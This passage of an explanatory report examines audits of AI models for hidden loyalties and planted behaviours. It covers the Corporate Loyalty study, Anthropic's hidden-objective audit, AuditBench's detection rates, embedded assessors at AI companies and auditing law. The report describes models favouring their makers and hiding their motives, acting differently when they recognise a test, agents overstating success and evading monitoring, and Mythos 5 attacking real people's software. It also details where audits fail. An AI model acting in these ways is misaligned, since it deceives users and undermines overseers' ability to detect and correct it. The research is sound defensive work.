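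These instructions may have stopped the searches without removing the tendency behind them. Two days earlier, xAI had written in the system prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", which suggests the company also thought the cause was in the model. A model that learned Musk's opinions in training could also follow them without searching, and users would then see no search that revealed his influence.

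In November 2025, Grok favoured Musk in a different way from the earlier searches, by praising him extravagantly. The Express Tribune's *Grok AI makes bizarre claims* (2025) reports that it ranked him above LeBron James for fitness, in posts that later disappeared. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning users had manipulated Grok, but Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* points out that the questions looked straightforward.

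### Do models protect the companies that made them?

A larger study, *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), has since tested whether models are less critical of the companies that made them. Finke and Casper collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models made by those companies to discuss the stories, using 25 kinds of question. Judge models scored how favourable each answer was.

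A simple comparison would be misleading, because some models are more positive about everything and some scandals are worse than others. The researchers therefore fitted this equation:

score = average + model + story + judge + question + θχ + error

The terms for model, story, judge and question account for the usual effect of each. χ is ½ when the story concerns the model's own company and −½ otherwise, so θ measures how much more favourable a model's answers are when the story is about its own company. A θ of 1 would mean the answers were always entirely favourable to the model's own company and entirely unfavourable to the others.

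| Company | θ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The results for the top four companies are very unlikely to be due to chance. Finke and Casper published their hypotheses and methods before running the test, so they could not choose the most striking comparison afterwards. They also corrected for testing seven companies. For each of the top four, the newest model showed the least partiality. Newer models may actually be less partial, or they may be better at detecting tests.

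One story was about Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions. When asked how a user should respond, Grok 4.3 recommended "No changes needed" and called the episode "a transient reasoning quirk". The researchers chose this as the most extreme example from Grok 4.3, so it isn't typical.

Finke and Casper tested only Llama models, through an API, so their result for Meta may not apply to its consumer chatbot. Arbabi and Kerschbaum found that Meta's chatbot answered sensitive questions about Meta differently from other models, while the open-weight Llama 4 did not.

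### From a measured bias to an intended loyalty

CrowdStrike found a difference in how often DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code with and without a trigger. This can't show that the trigger caused any particular flaw, since the model also wrote vulnerable code without one. The Grok evidence is easier to understand because anyone could see the search for Musk's posts, and xAI confirmed the behaviour. But the search doesn't show how much those posts changed the answer. Measuring that would require asking the same questions many times with and without access to the posts.

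Neither kind of evidence shows the intent that a hidden loyalty requires. Finke and Casper give three possible explanations for their results, and all three also fit the other two cases. The first, and the only one that would be a hidden loyalty, is that the company wanted the bias. The others are that the company caused it by accident, for example through its choice of training text, or that the model developed the goal without anyone directing it.

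There is better evidence of intent from an earlier episode at xAI. Finke and Casper cite a statement by Igor Babuschkin, the company's head of engineering, that a change to Grok's system prompt had instructed it to avoid sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Because the instruction named both men, somebody must have written it to protect them, although it does not show who approved it. No comparable evidence has come to light about Grok 4's searches or DeepSeek-R1's code.

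Both discoveries also depended on the bias having an obvious subject. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it concentrated on political biases that were "easy to anticipate and thus prove". Arbabi and Kerschbaum's method likewise can only confirm a bias about a subject the auditor already suspects. Grok's users didn't have to guess, but only because xAI displayed the model's searches, where they could see Musk's name. Grok's one-word answer, "Israel", would not have shown them whose opinion it had consulted. If a model favoured a little-known supplier or official, an auditor might test hundreds of names without including the right one. To learn how often auditors miss such a beneficiary, researchers need models in which they have planted the bias themselves.

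## Blind audits of models with planted hidden behaviour

In a blind audit, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second group, or an AI agent, tries to identify it. The organisers know the answer, so they can count how often the auditors miss it. If they also include ordinary models, they can count false alarms. Neither count is possible with a deployed product. When an audit of ChatGPT finds nothing, the model may have no hidden behaviour, or the auditor may have asked the wrong questions.

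### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which the organisers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. They invented 52 such errors. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, so Claude put chocolate in omelettes. It also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had a general objective and not just a set of separate behaviours. It didn't admit its reasons when people asked about them.

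Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Three teams answered correctly. They had a sample of the model's training data and found the small part that described the reward models' errors. They could then read the full list there or ask the model to describe them all. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

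That is discouraging for outside auditors, who normally can't see a company's training data either. But the teams also had different members, so a single failure is weak evidence that the data made the difference. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a small set of documents may not explain what is wrong with a real model.

The teams found other clues, but none explained the behaviour. The model added chocolate to a sushi recipe, rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, and sometimes revealed signs of the hidden behaviour when an auditor wrote the first words of its answer.

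The best-performing team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable subject. They gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and looked through the active features until they found one that responded to text about reward models' errors. Anthropic first thought this method had extracted hidden knowledge from the model, but later found that searching the training data for the same sentence turned up the documents about these errors just as well.

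The autoencoder did better in a harder test. When Anthropic searched the data using the chocolate omelette recipe, it found only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe related to reward models' errors. Anthropic switched these features on and off and showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

### AuditBench

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (February 2026) replaced them with an AI agent. They made 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, and each behaviour appears in four models trained in different ways. The team checked that all 56 showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

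Only one of the 14 behaviours is a loyalty to a state, in which the model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. A few others involve favouritism. One set of models promotes itself, another gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise, and another is sceptical of specific AI laws. The rest include inventing citations and defending the dignity of inanimate objects. The average success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well audits detect loyalties.

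The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens while investigating a model and then listed ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The team ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 audits per set. With the basic set, the agent could only write system prompts and chat. Each of the other sets added one tool. The table gives the main results.

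| Tool added to chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | The agent writes the start of the model's answer, has the model write the user's message, or has it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper | A second model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper | The same | 53.2% |
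| Text completion with a helper | The same | 58.0% |
| Petri | Summaries of conversations run by an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Pushes the model's internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |

Even with the best tool and ten guesses per audit, the agent missed the behaviour in 42% of audits. An auditor who had to make a single accusation would probably do worse. Success also depended heavily on how the team had trained the models. It averaged 51.3% in the easiest group and 22.2% in the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

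Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits rarely detected a narrow loyalty, even when the auditor knew whom the model favoured.

AuditBench measures misses much better than false alarms. Every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent is instructed to identify it, so the agent produces ten guesses whatever it finds. These results can't show how often the agent would wrongly report a hidden behaviour in an ordinary model.

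The organisers may also be unaware of some of their models' behaviour. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted, they found that in about a fifth of them the model had continued past the end of its answer and invented a reply from the user. They traced this to a mistake in the training data, corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Llama's own quirks remained, and the scoring counts an agent's report of one as a wrong guess, even though the behaviour is real.

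### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

Before running full audits, the team tested many of the tools on their own. In one of these tests, a language model that already knew the hidden behaviour checked whether a tool's output pointed towards it. This is much easier than the agent's task, because someone who knows that a model cheats on programming tests will see why a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications" matters. The agent saw features like this one and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, which was the planted behaviour, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

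Agents also neglected useful tools. They never used plain text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. When they could write the start of a model's answer, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. The helper model improved results largely because it did this work for them, trying many different inputs at once.

It was particularly good at finding the models that praised only Anthropic's researchers, which the agent rarely identified through chat alone. When the helper had these models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then ran a differential test, comparing how a model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits of two such models.

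Other tools misled agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. They found one behaviour more often, deferring to users who are wrong (41 of 64 audits, compared with 17). But they identified a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone.

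These results may be partly due to the agent, Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that extra help, such as the second model, may matter less as agents become more capable. But a more capable agent, like a human auditor, would still have to think of the right hypothesis.

### Weights compared with firmware

CISA found an internet address in the firmware of the Contec hospital monitor and could trace it to the functions that used it. Code consists of instructions with defined effects, so an analyst can find a function that has never run and work out what it would do.

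The weights of Llama 3.3 70B are about 70 billion numbers that determine everything the model does, but an auditor can't search them for a line such as "favour Russia" or for a beneficiary's name. With downloaded weights, she can run the model as often as she likes, on a copy that doesn't change and without the company's filters, which is an advantage over testing a website. But she sees only the behaviour that her prompts bring out, and she can't read the rest from the weights as she could from code.

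White-box tools partly make up for this. A sparse autoencoder feature, such as the "Chinese government alignment" feature that researchers identified in DeepSeek-R1, can suggest where to look, like a suspicious word in a firmware file. It doesn't show when the model uses the feature or why it is there. If changing the feature changes the model's answer, as with the chocolate omelette, the auditor has evidence that the feature helps cause that answer.

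In AuditBench, these tools helped with some models and not others. In the group easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On half of the 56 models, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The clearest gain was on a model sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this scepticism in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features included AI governance and criticism of government. But two black-box tools with a helper found it in 15. The team had also used this model when adjusting its tools, which may have inflated all of these results.

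Honesty steering did the most harm. A steered model often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In an audit of a real product, a false confession like this could look like strong evidence against the company.

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Loss of Oversight*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. They interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature, and found that companies are starting to use simple white-box methods in products, but that more advanced ones remain experimental and aren't yet reliable enough to take over if other methods fail. White-box methods also require access to the model's weights, so only people who work at the company or have its permission can use them on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

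### Models that recognise a test

The planted models in AuditBench do not have to notice that they are being audited, but newer models often notice. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let people supervise AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

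In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warned that existing techniques largely worked well but depended on properties of current models that were likely to erode. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that by December some of the decline had been faster than AISI expected.

Auditors may also learn less from a model's written reasoning, where users saw Grok 4 search for Musk's opinions. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

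A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. White-box tools connected the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse. Without those estimates, readers can't correct the audit's results for evaluation awareness.

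In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test with one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

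OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in ordinary use, where an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring did. A correct description and a false one shifted the results in opposite directions. These findings may be compatible with peralice's, since the line added in that experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

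An auditor therefore can't assume that a model always looks better in a test than it really is. This is a serious problem for differential tests. If an auditor compares her own prompts with real users' conversations, the model may recognise her prompts as a test, which adds another difference between the runs besides the one she means to test.

Comparing two test prompts is safer, as long as the model is equally likely to treat both as tests. That may not be true of politically sensitive prompts. A coding request that mentions Tibet for no obvious reason could look more like a test than the same request without it, which could explain part of the difference in the answers. This was probably a minor concern in 2025, when CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising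 tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 among them, so anyone who repeats CrowdStrike's experiment on a current DeepSeek model should check whether it recognises one prompt as a test more often than the other.

Bad behaviour in a test counts as evidence even if the model thinks the situation isn't real. During an AISI test of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm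 real people. They advise evaluators not to dismiss such behaviour just because the model mentioned a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, since the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

Researchers can reduce the problem by studying ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstating success in around 2%, and of evading monitoring in a similar share. The agents had little reason to think these sessions were tests. But nobody had planted the behaviour, so Zhang couldn't measure how many cases the study missed. An auditor looking for a loyalty this way would also need a large number of other people's conversations.

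### From planted behaviour to deployed products

AuditBench's success rates can't be applied directly to a commercial assistant, where rates could be higher or lower. Stronger auditing agents might find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour planted by a short, narrow round of training may be easier to detect than behaviour that develops more diffusely. Their main results also come from a single base model, and they told their agent that there was something to find.

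Even if the rates did carry over, a clean audit would be only modestly reassuring. Suppose a government department thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden loyalty. It commissions an audit that catches 58% of loyalties, as the best tool in AuditBench did for hidden behaviours in general, and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance is

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 0.045,

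or about 4.5%. With the 35.5% success rate of plain chat, it would be 6.7%.

An outside auditor of most commercial assistants would be closer to the second figure, or worse off. AuditBench classes text completion and user sampling as black-box tools because they don't look inside the model, but they need more control over its input than a consumer chat window gives. Users of ChatGPT's website also can't replace its system prompt, while even AuditBench's basic set-up let the agent add to the model's system prompt.

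The behaviour in these audits is planted in the model's weights, so even a thorough audit of a model could miss a preference that comes from an assistant's system prompt or search results. To rule out such a preference, an auditor would need to see what the provider's servers add to each request.

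## Inspecting the provider's side: Apple's servers and assessors inside AI companies

Outsiders can now get a partial view of a provider's servers in two ways. Apple publishes the software for the servers behind its AI features, and its devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running that software. Anthropic and OpenAI let researchers from other organisations work inside the company and publish some of what they learn. Apple's method is useful against undisclosed data flows but does little against hidden loyalties. Assessors inside a company could look for both, but their published assignments concern other risks.

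### How an iPhone checks a server

Apple's devices handle simpler AI requests themselves and send harder ones to Private Cloud Compute, a server system Apple announced in 2024. The servers have to decrypt each request so that the model can process it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that an ordinary provider's software could start logging users' data after an update without anyone outside noticing.

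Apple's system works like this:

1. Apple computes a measurement of each version of the server software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It enters the measurement in a public log, from which it can't remove an entry without detection.
2. Apple publishes the software itself, at the latest 90 days after the log entry.
3. When a server starts, its hardware accepts only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server. Nobody can load other code while it is running.
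4. The server sends out an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software it is running.
5. The user's device compares the attestation with the log. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
6. The server answers the request and deletes the data.

Apple also tries to stop an attacker from singling out one person. Requests carry no information that identifies the user, and they pass through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address. Someone who took over a single server would therefore struggle to direct a chosen victim's requests to it.

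The published software could also reveal server-side forwarding. If Apple's servers passed prompts to an advertising company, the code for doing so would have to be in software that researchers can download and analyze, much as NowSecure analyzed DeepSeek's app.

A new version may still handle requests for up to 90 days before anyone outside Apple can read it, so researchers might discover a problem only after it had affected users, though the log would preserve the evidence. Users also have to trust the hardware, because a compromised chip could attest to software it wasn't running. Apple photographs the components of each server before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when servers reach the data centre. But Apple designs the chips and writes the phone software that checks the attestation.

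The guarantees also cover only what a device sends to Private Cloud Compute. They don't apply to the App Store searches that Leith recorded, which Apple used to choose adverts.

### What researchers can examine, and a flaw they found

In October 2024, Apple released a set of research tools, after giving auditors and some security researchers early access. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that anyone with a suitable Mac can download each release, check that the log is consistent, and run a slightly modified server on it, where they can change the software and observe the effects. Apple also published the source code of a few important components, including those that filter the logs leaving a server and check attestations on the user's device.

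In its 2024 price list, Apple offered up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs the attacker's own code on a server with full permissions, and up to $50,000 for an accidental disclosure of data. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher named Drinor received $150,000 for a flaw in how some of the system's code handled file paths. That was the most Apple offered in 2024 for access to a user's request data from a privileged position on the network, so the flaw was probably serious, although Apple may have changed its prices since.

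The discovery supports outside inspection, and it also shows a limit of attestation. The device can check whether a server is running the logged version of the software but can't test whether that version is safe, so a server running a faulty published version still passes.

Apple changed the system considerably in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the new Siri runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini model and on Nvidia processors. The 2024 design relied on Apple's own chips to start the server, protect its keys and prove what it was running, so the documents from that year don't establish that the Nvidia machines offer the same proof.

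Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) covers Apple's response to these worries. According to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, Apple's software chief Craig Federighi told journalists that the company still doesn't store or have access to requests, and that outside researchers can continuously check the architecture. Apple also said that the new Siri doesn't use the infrastructure that serves Google's customers. Researchers can test whether outsiders can check the architecture by seeing if Apple logs and publishes the new servers' software as it did for the old ones.

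Google and Meta have built similar systems. Meta's Private Processing handles AI requests in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Under its design, another company keeps a log of software measurements, and researchers can inspect software images. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. When Google launched it in November 2025, the main outside evidence was a review by the security company NCC Group. A commissioned review can be thorough, but other researchers can't repeat it without the same access.

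### A loyal server with a disloyal model

Proof of which software a server runs shows where the data can go, but not whom the model's answers favour. Apple promises to publish the operating system, applications and other executable programs. Its research tools, however, run demonstration models, so a researcher can use them to follow a prompt through the server without testing the model that answers real users.

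Publishing the production model's weights would help, but auditors still couldn't search them for a preference. Apple's servers would pass the same checks even if the Gemini-based model behind Siri tended to recommend Google's products, though there is no evidence that it does.

A system prompt is easier to inspect because it is ordinary text. If a provider included it in the logged software and logged every change to it, researchers could read any instruction to favour a sponsor, even one added for a week and then deleted. Many companies would be reluctant to do this because they treat their prompts as trade secrets.

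### METR's terms at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access to the company, similar to an employee's. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive this access. Anthropic argues that it can't publish some safety-relevant information because it is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, but that evaluators can see this information and report their conclusions.

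EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it also decides whether information falls into one of those categories.

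Redaction can withhold much of the evidence behind an assessor's conclusions, as a report from November shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

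For that report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the set categories in its October announcement. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what that evidence showed. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, did better in this respect, because it stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

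Investigators of a hidden loyalty could face the same difficulty, since a company could plausibly claim that its training data, system prompts and internal messages are confidential.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research set out its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of all four assignments.

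| Assessor | What it examines | Scale or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed during training, and later its monitoring systems | One large training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards | Six weeks, starting in early December |
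| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training, using white-box tools | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors can see much that outsiders can't. Apollo gets relevant training data, unreleased models and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Training data helped the successful teams in Anthropic's blind audit. Transluce can read models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests.

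Even so, Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

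That restriction matters a lot for detecting hidden loyalties, because an employee who knew of a secret instruction would hardly want OpenAI to learn about the conversation first.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information from what it publishes, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce controls the text of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

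OpenAI can also request delays. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's September principles include time to fix problems that assessors find before publication. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it would be harder to defend for an undisclosed data flow, since users would keep sending data without knowing where it went.

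These terms are still better than the old ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. One excerpt also treats the terms of the agreement as confidential. Apollo and Transluce can now tell readers what OpenAI did and didn't let them do.

### What nobody has asked the assessors to check

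None of the published assignments covers the sharing of users' data with other companies or the influence of advertisers on answers. An assessor inside OpenAI could check its promise about adverts directly, and one at Anthropic could find out which companies receive data about Claude users. These checks might be less technically demanding than searching for deception in a training run.

The assessors' existing assignments partly cover hidden loyalties. If an employee or an outsider had secretly trained a model to serve someone else, Apollo might notice, because the model would be acting against its developer's intentions. Transluce could find that OpenAI's tests for manipulation overlook favouritism towards a particular company or state.

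But a loyalty that OpenAI itself had ordered would be in line with the developer's intentions, so a model with that loyalty might pass every test of whether it undermines OpenAI's control. To catch the loyalty, an assessor would need to check whether the model serves its users.

Anthropic's programme could be broader. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei describing the evaluators' job as checking that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of models and their training processes. That job could reasonably include searching for hidden loyalties. But METR's first report under closer access was about the speed of AI research.

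### Guests of the company

Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks. The comparison is weakest on authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it. EU law requires audits of some very large online services, but Anthropic and OpenAI set up these programmes voluntarily. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who take part.

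Gyges argues that METR isn't independent enough either. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November report, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI.

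Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that the company turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work.

Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its assessment. METR prominently stated that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence, which is some sign that METR will publish things its host might dislike. This doesn't show what would happen after a seriously damaging finding. Expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic, but a company could narrow the next assignment or choose a more lenient assessor, and few outsiders would notice.

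### Governments as interested parties

Public funding and legal rights of access would make assessors less dependent on the companies. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators. But government support also carries a risk, because a government may itself want a model to favour it.

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman make this argument about the United States in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. They write that only executive branch agencies are in a position to test models for secret loyalties. Those agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to China or to an AI company, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president or a senior official. The executive branch also has plenty of influence over the companies, because it awards defence contracts worth up to $200 million each,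 controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. A company might even bias its model without being asked, hoping for faster approval or a better chance at a contract.

The essay gives no example of an American model with such a loyalty, so this is an argument about incentives. It is still a good reason not to rely on one agency's clean result. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to create a technical team outside the executive branch, with legal authority to test the models that government offices use. Members of Congress have their own political interests, but those interests differ from the president's often enough for a second evaluator to be useful.

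The essay overestimates what such a team could achieve. It suggests that companies could resist pressure from a future government by saying credibly that an audit would detect any hidden objective. But even the best tools in AuditBench often missed the planted behaviour, so an official who wanted a secret loyalty built in might accept the risk of discovery.

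## What the law lets an outside auditor do

The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI have the companies' permission to inspect their systems. The researchers who tested Echo speakers, browser assistants and chatbot websites generally didn't have permission, so whether such work is legal depends on general laws about wiretapping, computer crime, copyright and contracts. An auditor can usually record her own laptop's traffic legally. She may break a contract if she uses a script to enter her questions, and she could commit a crime if she logs in to a company's server with a password she found in its app.

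### Recording traffic

The US Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept other people's electronic communications. It exempts anyone who is a party to the communication or has one party's consent, unless they intercept it to commit a crime or a civil wrong. A researcher who sends prompts from her own phone through a decrypting proxy is a party to that exchange. The law is slightly less clear about background reports, like those from the Unitree robot, because the owner didn't write them. But she owns the robot and the data describes her use of it, so it is hard to see whose privacy she would be invading.

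An auditor may need consent to record other people's communications. California, for example, generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so someone auditing a smart speaker in a shared flat needs her flatmates' agreement. The Echo researchers avoided this problem by using a synthetic voice.

In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit outsiders from tapping or storing communications without the users' consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any recording that contains information about an identifiable person. Its exception for purely personal activities doesn't cover a university project. Researchers therefore need a legal basis for keeping such data, and they must collect no more than the project requires.

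Testing with invented users avoids most privacy-law problems, since a persona's request for a pregnancy test reveals no real person's medical information. Using real accounts is harder, because an auditor who logs in to her own e-mail to test a browser assistant may record messages from dozens of people who know nothing about the study. Chatbot conversations donated by volunteers may also include health information, for which the GDPR sets stricter conditions.

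Users have sued chatbot companies under the same wiretap laws, as in *Doe v. Perplexity*. An auditor's recordings may become evidence in such cases, which is another reason to document clearly whose device and account produced them.

### Fake accounts and automated questions

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law on computer crime, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Auditors have long worried that this could cover anyone who breaks a website's rules, for example by signing up under a false name.

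The U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) made that reading much less likely. Van Buren, a police sergeant, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for a private purpose. The Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access. It described the question as "gates-up-or-down": a person either can or cannot enter a system, or an area within it. Someone who is allowed to open a folder doesn't break this law by opening it for a forbidden reason.

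In a footnote, however, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether contracts and policies do too. An auditor with fake accounts needs to know, because she can get into a chatbot's website even when its terms of service prohibit her access.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had already answered this question in the auditors' favour in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). Two computer scientists at Northeastern University wanted to test whether job websites discriminate by race or gender. They planned to create fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs, and compare how the sites ranked the candidates. They would mark the profiles and postings as fake, but they admitted that the plan would still break the sites' terms.

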